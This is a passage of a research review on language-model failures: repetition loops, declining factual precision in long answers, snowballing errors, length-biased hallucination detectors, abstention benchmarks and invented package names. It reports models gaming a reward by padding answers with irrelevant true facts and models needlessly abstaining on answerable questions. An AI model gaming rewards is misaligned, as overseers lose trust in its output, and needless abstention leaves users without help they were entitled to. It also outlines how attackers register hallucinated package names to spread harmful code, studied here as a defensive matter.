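| Repetition dropout | Attention in training | 32.6% → 2.1% | Much worse prediction of human text | GPT-2 |
| Antidoom | Training, at one token per loop | Loops 10.2% → 1.4% and 22.9% → 1% | Overtraining harms the model | LFM2.5-2.6B, Qwen3.5-4B; no gain on Gemma 4 E4B |
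| Neuron and expert edits | Weights | Loops in 46 → 12 of 384 outputs | Less complete lists from E2B | Four Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.5-4B, LFM2.5-1.2B |
| LoopGuard | Cache, while writing | Loops 93.5–100% → 1.3–2.7% | Loses part of the context; can miss reworded loops | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B |

Most of these remedies reduce self-reinforcement or change how tokens are chosen. They do not directly help a model that cannot find a useful next step, which Pipis and colleagues identified as one way that loops begin. Stopping a loop is therefore enough only if the model can then find such a step.

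In mathematics, the model can often reach the answer, so judging remedies by loop rate alone can lead to the wrong choice. In jiguack's trial, a version of Qwen3.5-9B retrained with Antidoom's method looped more often (27 percent) than the untrained model did with a penalty of 1.10 (12 percent). But the retrained model corrected 26 wrong answers and spoiled 5 right ones, while the penalty corrected 21 and spoiled 10. Accuracy can also hide loops. On 18 of the 153 problems, the untrained model found the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

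jiguack also tried leaving the loop alone. When the reasoning had used up its budget, the program closed it and wrote the opening words of a final answer for the model to complete. On 49 harder problems, this rescued eight answers and spoiled none, raising accuracy from 55 to 71 percent. All eight had previously run to the limit without giving an answer. Another 14 runs that had failed to finish still ended in wrong answers.

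Requests for facts are different, because reasoning cannot give a model an episode title it never learned. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the two larger Gemma models up to 8,000 tokens for the lists that caused the most trouble. The table shows how 48 outputs in each condition ended.

| Model and condition | Tight or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Natural end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unchanged | 17 | 17 | 14 |
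| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, penalty of 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited, with penalty | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, unchanged | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, penalty of 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited, with penalty | 7 | 19 | 22 |

The edits removed many loops, but fewer outputs reached a natural end, because the models kept correcting themselves in new words. Looping on these lists was largely due to missing knowledge. The penalty helped more outputs end, especially in the 26B model, but a finished list can still contain invented titles. It would be better for the model to leave an unknown title blank and go on to the next episode.

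## Fact-checking studies of long answers

An answer that ends properly can still be partly invented. Longer answers usually contain more false claims because they contain more claims. It is harder to tell whether the share of false claims also rises with length, which would mean that factual precision falls.

### Precision at different lengths

Zhao and colleagues built their fact-checking method, BAFE, to answer this question. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, and used greedy decoding throughout.

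The precision of the biographies fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. These declines are small, but the share of unsupported claims rose by more than 60 percent in both tasks.

Most of the decline in the biographies seems to come early. If every 100 words contain about the same number of claims, the figures imply a precision of about 90 percent for the second hundred words and 89 percent for the last three hundred. Measurements by sentence fit this estimate, with a precision of 97.1 percent in the first sentence, 92.0 percent in the second and 90.8 percent in all sentences after the first. Errors are unusually rare in the opening of a biography because it gives the facts that the most sources repeat.

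One of the biographies was of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. In the 100-word version, he was chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010 to October 2011. In the 200-word version, he was appointed in 2009, which the fact-check did not support.

Five hundred words, or about 3,000 characters, is a short answer for a current model. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, the average answer lengths of 12 models in August 2026 ranged from 6,522 characters for Hy3 to 23,679 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhao and colleagues' percentages are therefore weak evidence of how precise such answers are. Lengths also vary so much that differences between models can easily be due to length.

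### Three possible causes

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline, using the biographies.

**Errors breed errors.** The researchers marked each claim 0 if it was supported and 1 if it was not, then measured how strongly each mark, *x*<sub>t</sub>, was related to the mark *k* claims later:

*r*<sub>k</sub> = Σ(*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x̄*)(*x*<sub>t+k</sub> − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x̄*)²

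Here *x̄* is the average mark in the answer. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances. The researchers also planted errors in the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue. Precision in the second sentence fell from 92.0 to 91.5 percent. Across all sentences after the first, it rose from 90.8 to 91.2 percent.

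To test whether a longer context reduces precision, the researchers had the model write a section on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. They varied the first section from 100 to 500 words and checked only the second. Its precision stayed between 92.2 and 92.8 percent.

**The model runs out of well-known facts.** In one condition, the model wrote two 400-word answers, each on a single topic, such as early life or career. In the other, it wrote two answers that each had 200 words on one topic and 200 on the other. Both conditions produced 400 words per topic, but the second let the model use its safest facts twice. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher in the second condition. For early life and personal life, for example, it rose from 82.5 to 85.4 percent.

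The tests left only the third explanation, which the researchers call facts exhaustion. The test of long context is convincing for texts of this size, because it varied the amount of preceding text while keeping the topic and length of the checked section the same. The planted errors are a weaker test, since a wrong birth date affects little else in a biography. A false profession might have caused more errors. The researchers also could not examine GPT-4o's internals, so they inferred exhaustion from its answers.

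### Snowballing

An earlier study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), found that errors lead to further errors. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly, and the models then justified their wrong answers with at least one false claim. When tested on those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. In a hypothetical case, a model that has just denied that 97 is prime might add that 97 is 7 × 13, although it can multiply 7 by 13 correctly. The researchers called this effect snowballing. Their results show that some false claims do not come from missing knowledge.

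The two studies are compatible because their tasks differ. An explanation has to support the answer before it, so a wrong answer requires a false explanation. Most facts in a biography depend less on each other.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for snowballing in long answers from 11 open models with reasoning switched off. A Claude model with web search checked the claims. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on open-domain questions. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

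| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The decline within answers is much steeper than in GPT-4o's biographies. The largest model had the smallest share of unsupported claims at both the start and the end of answers, so the table does not support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. Its share rose by about 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The relative increase looks large mainly because the starting rate was so low.

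A claim was also more likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one. This ratio also depends on the starting rate. In the smallest model, 74 percent of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. The two ratios correspond to correlations between neighbouring claims of roughly 0.06 and 0.2, not far from the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found. Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure episode, so both can be wrong without one error causing the other.

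To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one that was writing. Let δ(*x*) be the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for token *x*, and μ its average. Where the models disagreed strongly, the program replaced the writing model's probability *p*(*x*) with one proportional to

*p*(*x*) × *e*^(−λ(δ(*x*) − μ)² + νδ(*x*))

The squared term makes tokens less likely if the disagreement about them is far from the average. λ sets the strength of this effect, and ν keeps the average disagreement the same. In six models, the method removed 35 to 74 percent of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Many of the errors that follow a first one are therefore avoidable. The result does not prove that the first error caused the later ones, because the program used the stronger model's probabilities to prevent them. Chakrabarti describes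 the result as a ceiling, since a user who had the stronger model could ask it instead.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times, and a high value suggests that the model is guessing. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. These later false claims were almost four times as common as the first ones, so a detector based on the model's uncertainty would be weakest on the most common kind of error.

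*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines chains of AI agents in which each works from the previous one's output. Over four stages, a checkable false fact became part of a narrative and then of an approved conclusion, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points. Using the same checking tools at every handoff instead of only at the end reduced the share of surviving hallucinations by 42.2 points.

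### Hallucinations at the end of summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* that long summaries became less accurate towards the end, even though the models had the source text to draw on and should not have run out of facts in the same way. They gave four models Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for summaries of up to 30 percent of the source's length, or as much as 2,000 words for the longest articles.

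The researchers split each summary into claims, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how well the source supported each one. They then divided the summary into five equal parts and measured the drop at the end as the average score of the first four parts minus that of the last, multiplied by 100. For Llama 3.1 8B, the drop was between 3.3 and 11.8 points, depending on the length of the source. Llama's scores also tended to fall at the end of summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Scores fell for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini too, but Mistral 7B's drop was zero or negative for six of the eight source lengths.

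The scoring model compared each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so it could give a low score to a sentence that correctly combined several pieces. Such sentences may be more common near the end of a summary. However, scores for human-written summaries of news articles, calculated using the same method, dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, so the scoring alone is less likely to have produced the decline in the models' summaries. The scores are also not percentages of true claims. A different method, which used GPT-4 as the judge, rated the Llama summaries 79 to 87 percent faithful overall.

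Yang and colleagues suspect that a model gives too much attention to its own text as the summary grows. Llama gave its final sentence nearly four times as much attention as its first or middle one, while Mistral gave all three about the same amount. This is a correlation based mainly on two models, and nobody altered the attention to see whether the hallucinations changed.

The researchers tried four remedies on Llama, with sources of 7,000 tokens.

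| Method | Average of first four parts | Last part | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.743 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarise sections separately, then merge (BooookScore) | 0.770 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Attend to only part of the text (MInference) | 0.760 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Train on long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.765 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Favour the source over learned knowledge (AdaCAD) | 0.798 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

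Summarising in sections worked best, although it avoids the task of writing one long summary directly from a long source. AdaCAD has the largest drop because the earlier parts improved while the last part scored the same as in the unchanged model.

### Moving hallucinations earlier

If position itself caused hallucinations, they should stay near the end whatever the model is writing about. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested this with three models that describe pictures. In ordinary descriptions of 500 photographs, invented objects tended to appear late. The researchers then made two changes:

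- They cropped each photograph to the central third of its area, which left fewer objects to describe.
- They put two sentences about the photograph in the prompt and asked the model for other details.

Both changes made the invented objects appear earlier. The more description the prompt contained, the earlier they appeared. Zheng and colleagues explain that the model runs out of objects it can recognise and then fills out the description with likely ones. This closely resembles facts exhaustion, except that the facts come from a picture instead of memory.

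The invented objects were also fairly predictable. When the researchers used five different prompts for each photograph, about 70 percent of the invented objects appeared in more than one of the five descriptions. Zheng and colleagues used this regularity to reduce hallucinations. They asked the model to imagine what might lie outside the frame and collected the objects it kept suggesting. They combined these with objects that had a suspicious attention pattern, then made the model less likely to mention any of them. With greedy decoding, the share of LLaVA 1.5's descriptions that contained an invented object fell from 52.2 to 41.6 percent, while the average length hardly changed.

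The picture models were small and are now old, and their results may not carry over to text summaries. But the experiment shows that a model can have little left to add late in its output. Yang and colleagues did not test for this. One test would be to ask for the same summary with its topics in a different order.

### Length as a detector

Because wrong answers tend to be longer, length alone can help to identify them. *The Illusion of Progress* tested this on short factual questions, comparing length with detectors that analyse a model's uncertainty or internal states. Each score in the table is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. EigenScore measures how consistent the model's internal states are across several answers.

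| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Average answer length beat EigenScore at detecting hallucinations on Mistral and came close on Llama. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely be a compute-heavy way to measure length. However, the study counted refusals as hallucinations, which could explain part of length's success, because a refusal is often longer than a two-word answer.

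Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion about length. It did well when they graded answers by the words shared with a reference answer, but it came last when another model judged whether the answers were right. Their explanation is that the detectors and the grading can share a bias:

1. Many detectors multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for 5 tokens and 0.12 for 20, so the longer answer looks more doubtful.
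2. Grading by shared words penalises extra words, so it often marks a long answer as wrong even when it is right.
3. The detector and the grader then agree about long answers, and the detector appears to have found errors.

*The Illusion of Progress* produced the same distortion deliberately. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised a detector's apparent score from 0.852 to 0.964 on one set of questions, although the repetition added no facts.

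Many studies label a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains any false claim. If 2 percent of claims were false at every length, the compounding formula would put an error in 18 percent of answers with 10 claims and 64 percent of answers with 50. Length would then predict hallucination well even though precision never changed. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that one model's hallucination rate rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth of answers to 85 percent in the longest, and this labeling method probably explains part of the rise. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of reports on chest X-rays, length predicted hallucination with a score of 0.782 overall but only 0.449, slightly worse than chance, for narrow questions with short answers.

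If a study doesn't account for length, a detector that only recognises long answers can seem to recognise false ones. Some newer studies check for this. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results separately for short and long outputs, and its detector outperformed a judge model in every group. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measures how closely its detector's scores still follow length among answers that are equally correct. The link almost disappeared on one set of questions, but a weak link remained on another.

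### Reasoning and search

Early reasoning models made more factual errors in long answers, even though reasoning gives a model room to check its facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured hallucination rate as the share of claims that were unsupported. The rate was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for comparable models without reasoning. They suggest that the models were trained on mathematics and code with too little attention to facts. A survey from January 2026, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, calls the question open because studies disagree about whether a complete course of training removes the problem.

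Search makes a larger difference, at least for biographies. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without retrieved documents in the prompt, using a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. For Qwen3-14B, retrieval raised the score from 43.5 to 87.6 on biographies and from 70.7 to 81.8 on a broader set of questions. One would expect this if missing facts were the main problem. However, Luo and colleagues did not vary answer length, so their results do not show whether precision falls more slowly as answers get longer when a model can look things up. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues repeated Zhao and colleagues' length experiment with reasoning or search.

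### Leaving out uncertain claims

A model can also avoid false claims by leaving out the details it is unsure of, which is a form of abstention. When Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-14B to abstain from whole answers, its average score across five tests fell from 67.5 to 44.2 because it withheld so much correct information.

Their own method teaches a reasoning model to drop individual claims:

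1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer as usual.
2. A fact-checking program finds what share of the claims in each reasoning step is supported and labels the step reliable or unreliable.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new.
4. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so that it learns to produce both by itself.

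This training raised Qwen3-14B's average score to 73.1 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 61.5 to 71.8. The answers got shorter when the researchers changed reliable labels to unreliable ones, and longer when they did the reverse. The labels therefore influenced what the models included.

The full method shortened the Qwen3 models' answers by 56 to 63 percent, but their reasoning by only 3 to 13 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from brevity alone, since a shorter answer needs fewer obscure facts. A fair control would be the original model instructed to write less than half as much. The score also caps recall at a set number of supported claims, as SAFE does, so it may not reflect some of the information lost in the shorter answers.

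Other training methods also tend to shorten answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this tendency, and also found that supervising the reasoning did little to improve long answers. Chen and colleagues got shorter answers too when they rewarded precision alone. When they also rewarded detail, a model could earn reward by adding correct facts that didn't address the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

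They therefore used a reward with three parts:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *R* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ are weights. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail with diminishing returns, and the third discourages irrelevant facts. The trained model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower on average than the original model's, and its answers contained 23 percent more supported claims, so greater precision does not always require a shorter answer. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) goes further by giving the training program a list of key points that each answer should cover.

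Filtering claims after the model has written them can remove most of them. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) filtered 3,528 claims from GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. To keep the error rate below 30 percent, the filter discarded more than two thirds of the claims. It also did not turn the remaining claims back into readable prose.

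## Comparisons of models that abstain with models that guess

Training can teach a model to leave out claims it is unsure of. Models also differ in how often they do this before any retraining, and researchers measure the difference by giving many models the same questions, including some the models cannot answer.

### Near misses in a long document

Besides the copying test, Chroma ran two tests in 2025 in which a model read a long text and wrote a short answer. In one, the company hid a sentence among essays or research papers and asked the model, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The hidden sentence gave the answer, which was to write every week. Chroma then added up to four distractors, sentences that nearly fit the question.

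| Advice in the distractor | Why it is the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Write every day | It came from a professor |
| Write each essay in five styles | It was the classmate's worst advice |
| Write each essay in three styles | The classmate was from high school |
| Write each essay in four styles | The writer no longer thinks it was the best |

In Chroma's test, one distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. The Claude models gave the fewest wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in particular tended to reply that they could find no answer. The GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often confidently. Refusals hardly affected the results, because models refused only 69 of 194,480 requests across all of Chroma's tests of this kind.

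The text always contained the right sentence, so abstaining was also a mistake. It was less harmful than a wrong answer such as "five different styles", because a user who gets no answer knows to keep looking.

### Caution on long chat histories

Chroma's other test used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot. Each model was tested on the full histories, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and on short versions of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better on the short versions, and the gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they abstained so often on the full histories. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did worse on the full histories than older Claude models.

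The question about how many days passed between the gardening workshop and planting the tomato saplings came from this test. Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that "the specific dates for these events are not provided in the chat history". Reasoning improved the scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

Chroma had removed 38 questions that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. That made the scoring cleaner, but it left no question on which abstaining would have been right, so the test could measure only how much abstaining lowered a model's score.

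### The standing in late 2026

AA-Omniscience is a more recent comparison in which models must answer questions from memory on 42 topics in six domains, according to Jackson and colleagues. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, so older scores are not directly comparable with current ones.

The table covers only the questions that each model did not answer correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of these questions that the model answered wrongly. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

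| Model | Effort | Wrong answers | Abstentions and partly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | 96% |

These figures come from Artificial Analysis. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the one for GPT-6.2 Astra, the results page *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives those for Argon and for Carbon at medium effort, and the October article on the release of Gemini 4 Carbon gives the other two. Carbon's rate almost triples between medium and high effort, so comparing models at different effort settings can mislead.

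A model can answer many questions correctly and still have a high hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy in the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 also has the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It must therefore get about 12 percent wrong and abstain or be partly right on the other 9 percent, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57 percent. Fable 5.2 guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra when it lacks an answer, but it makes few errors overall because it seldom lacks one.

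Suppose another model had an accuracy of 50 percent and a hallucination rate of 4 percent. Out of 100 questions, it would get two wrong, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2, but it would leave 48 without a full answer.

Models could have trained on the test's public questions. This probably does not explain the ranking, because the average difference between scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points across 86 models.

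### Why the order changed

In Chroma's tests, the Claude models abstained more than the others. On AA-Omniscience in late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed nearly as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the Gemini models abstained the most. The change could come from the task, since Chroma's tests required models to find an answer in a text, while AA-Omniscience tests memory. It could also come from the models, since the companies had replaced all of them by then.

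When AA-Omniscience, a test of memory, came out in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led the overall index. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, mainly to accuracy. These results were much like those of Chroma's reading tests, which suggests that the tendency to abstain or guess depends on the model.

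*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer check because it covers some of the same models as Chroma. Its program picks a random subject from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For example, it asked for the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A filter first separates the replies into abstentions, replies about the right subject, and all other replies. Only replies about the right subject go on to a check of the three facts. Each of 25 models answered 10 sets of 150 questions.

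The table shows the outcome per 100 questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Abstained | Described the wrong subject | Described the right subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 7 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37 | 7 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 14 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 11 | 89 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4 | 22 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 7 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50 | 4 | 46 |

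Claude Sonnet 4 abstained and GPT-4.1 guessed, as in Chroma's tests, although this time they had no text to read and had to answer from memory. The new order is therefore more likely due to changes in the models than to the move from reading to recall. Running Chroma's tests on the current models would settle the question.

The table also shows that a model's developer is a poor guide to whether it will abstain or guess. GPT-5 mini abstained on half the questions, while GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from earlier the same year, abstained on almost none. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely abstained, yet its successors now have some of the lowest hallucination rates. Part of the difference between the Gemini models may come from AA-Omniscience's instructions, which state that abstaining is better than being wrong.

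The ranking of models can change within months. In earlier AA-Omniscience results, from the time of GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 percent, and a net score of 20, so it got about 37 percent of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 86 percent.

### Similar knowledge, different behaviour

In Robertson and colleagues' test, abstaining more often helped one small model give fewer wrong answers than another with about the same knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8 percent of their replies. Llama abstained on 31.2 percent of the questions and described the wrong subject on 30.0 percent, while Gemma abstained on 2.5 percent and described the wrong subject on 58.7 percent.

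Llama gave half as many wrong descriptions as the other model and at least as many correct ones. The models are only roughly matched in knowledge, because Llama might have correctly described some of the subjects on which it abstained. If so, Llama has more knowledge than the other model, and some of its abstentions were unnecessary. The filter also makes mistakes, agreeing with human judges 79 percent of the time.

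### Questions about things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined parts of real concepts to create 62,411 invented ones, which no model could have learned about. Examples include "entermolecule chemistry", made from "nuclear chemistry", and an event called "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model judged whether each reply abstained. Any reply that did not abstain counted as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate here is a share of all replies.

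The table shows the rates for some of the models on a sample of the invented terms.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
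| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

Models usually recognised an invented term when asked directly whether it existed, but were far more likely to define it as if it were real when asked what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted invented terms 6 percent of the time when asked the first question and 42 percent when asked the second. The models therefore often had the information they needed to abstain, but did not use it when the question assumed the term was real.

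Neither larger models nor models with specialised training reliably hallucinated less. Qwen3 models improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version gave a place for 43 percent of invented events and works, compared with 16 percent for the 14-billion version. Among models trained on medical text, MedGemma hallucinated less often than the general model it came from (47 against 90 percent), but BioMistral hallucinated more often than its general model (76 against 67 percent). SaulLM, a legal model, had a rate of 90 percent, compared with 64 percent for its general counterpart.

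A model could get a perfect score on this test by declining every question, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts. Most models abstained selectively. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, which did best on the invented concepts, also tended to abstain more often on common real ones, so some of their success came from abstaining more in general.

The invented concepts are a fair substitute for obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare concepts and 0.31 with those on common ones. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search helps current chatbots abstain, probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing. Search helps less with a rare term that returns a few pages.

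### Flawed evidence

A model can also go wrong when it has a document that doesn't support an answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) started with questions that leading models could answer from the documents supplied, then changed the question or the documents in one of 176 ways. In one example, they replaced "the East India Company" with "the company" in a question about when it took control of India, and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage. Other changes removed a necessary fact or added a contradiction. At the mildest level of difficulty, the question remained answerable, so the test could also detect needless abstention.

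The models had to answer each question or give a code for the reason they could not. Muhamed and colleagues call giving a code refusal, but this report calls it abstention. With a single document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, abstained for the right reason on 73.0 percent of the unanswerable questions. With several documents, its rate was 36.1 percent, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4 percent.

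Averages over the models in each version show that both kinds of error were more common with several documents.

| Question | One document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, but the model abstained | 34% | 46% |
| A fact was missing, but the model answered | 12% | 57% |
| The evidence was contradictory, but the model answered | 12% | 44% |

The first row probably overstates needless abstention in ordinary use, since even the answerable questions had undergone a small change meant to cause doubt.

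Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other, with a correlation of −0.78 in the single-document version. GPT-4o was the extreme case, answering only 4.3 percent of the questions on which it should have abstained but declining more than 60 percent of those it should have answered. Chroma saw the opposite pattern in GPT models. The prompt may have contributed, because its list of codes for declining shows that declining is an option.

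### Whether reasoning helps

Kirichenko and colleagues found in *AbstentionBench* that training a model to reason made it worse at abstaining, even though reasoning gives it a chance to notice that it lacks an answer. Jung and Gonen consider their results consistent with this, since two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and the distilled DeepSeek model, hallucinated more than most of the others. Their comparison is weaker evidence, because the models differ in much more than reasoning, and Gemma 3, which doesn't reason, did worst.

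The amount of reasoning seems to matter less than the training, and its effect is inconsistent. In Jung and Gonen's test, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. When Muhamed and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens, the improvement was less than one percentage point. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more at the higher reasoning setting.

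At medium and high effort, gpt-oss-20b also tended to reason until it hit the output limit without answering. Jung and Gonen left these replies out of their rates, so the improvement at medium effort applies only to replies that finished. Lazaridis and colleagues also saw Gemma models keep writing, without guessing or abstaining, when asked for lists of facts the models didn't know.

### Invented software packages

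Programs rely on packages, collections of ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name, upload harmful code and wait for someone to install it.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models almost 40,000 programming prompts each and checked the package names in the replies against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. The table's last column is calculated from the two columns before it.

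| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Prompts declined or without usable code | Replies with an invented package, all prompts | The same, without declined prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.27% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.77% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.11% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 1.97% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
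| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.51% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst when invented packages are counted per package mention and best when they are counted per reply. It does well per reply because it produced no code for nearly a third of the prompts, and a reply without code can't contain an invented package. Without those prompts, it ranks in the middle. The missing code is not necessarily abstention, since the count includes empty replies and Churilov ran this model with minimal reasoning to save money.

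In the 2024 study whose prompts Churilov reused, invented names made up an average of 5.2 percent of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones. In the new test, the only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did not have a notably higher rate than the commercial models. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering one package. Such registrations are still uncommon, and only about 1 percent of the invented names had real packages six months later. However, at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted harmful code at some point.

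The risk grows with the size of the program. If 4 percent of package names were invented and errors were independent, a program with 10 packages would have a 34 percent chance of containing at least one invented name. Real errors probably cluster around obscure packages, so the chance would be lower for a program that uses only popular ones.

### From short answers to long ones

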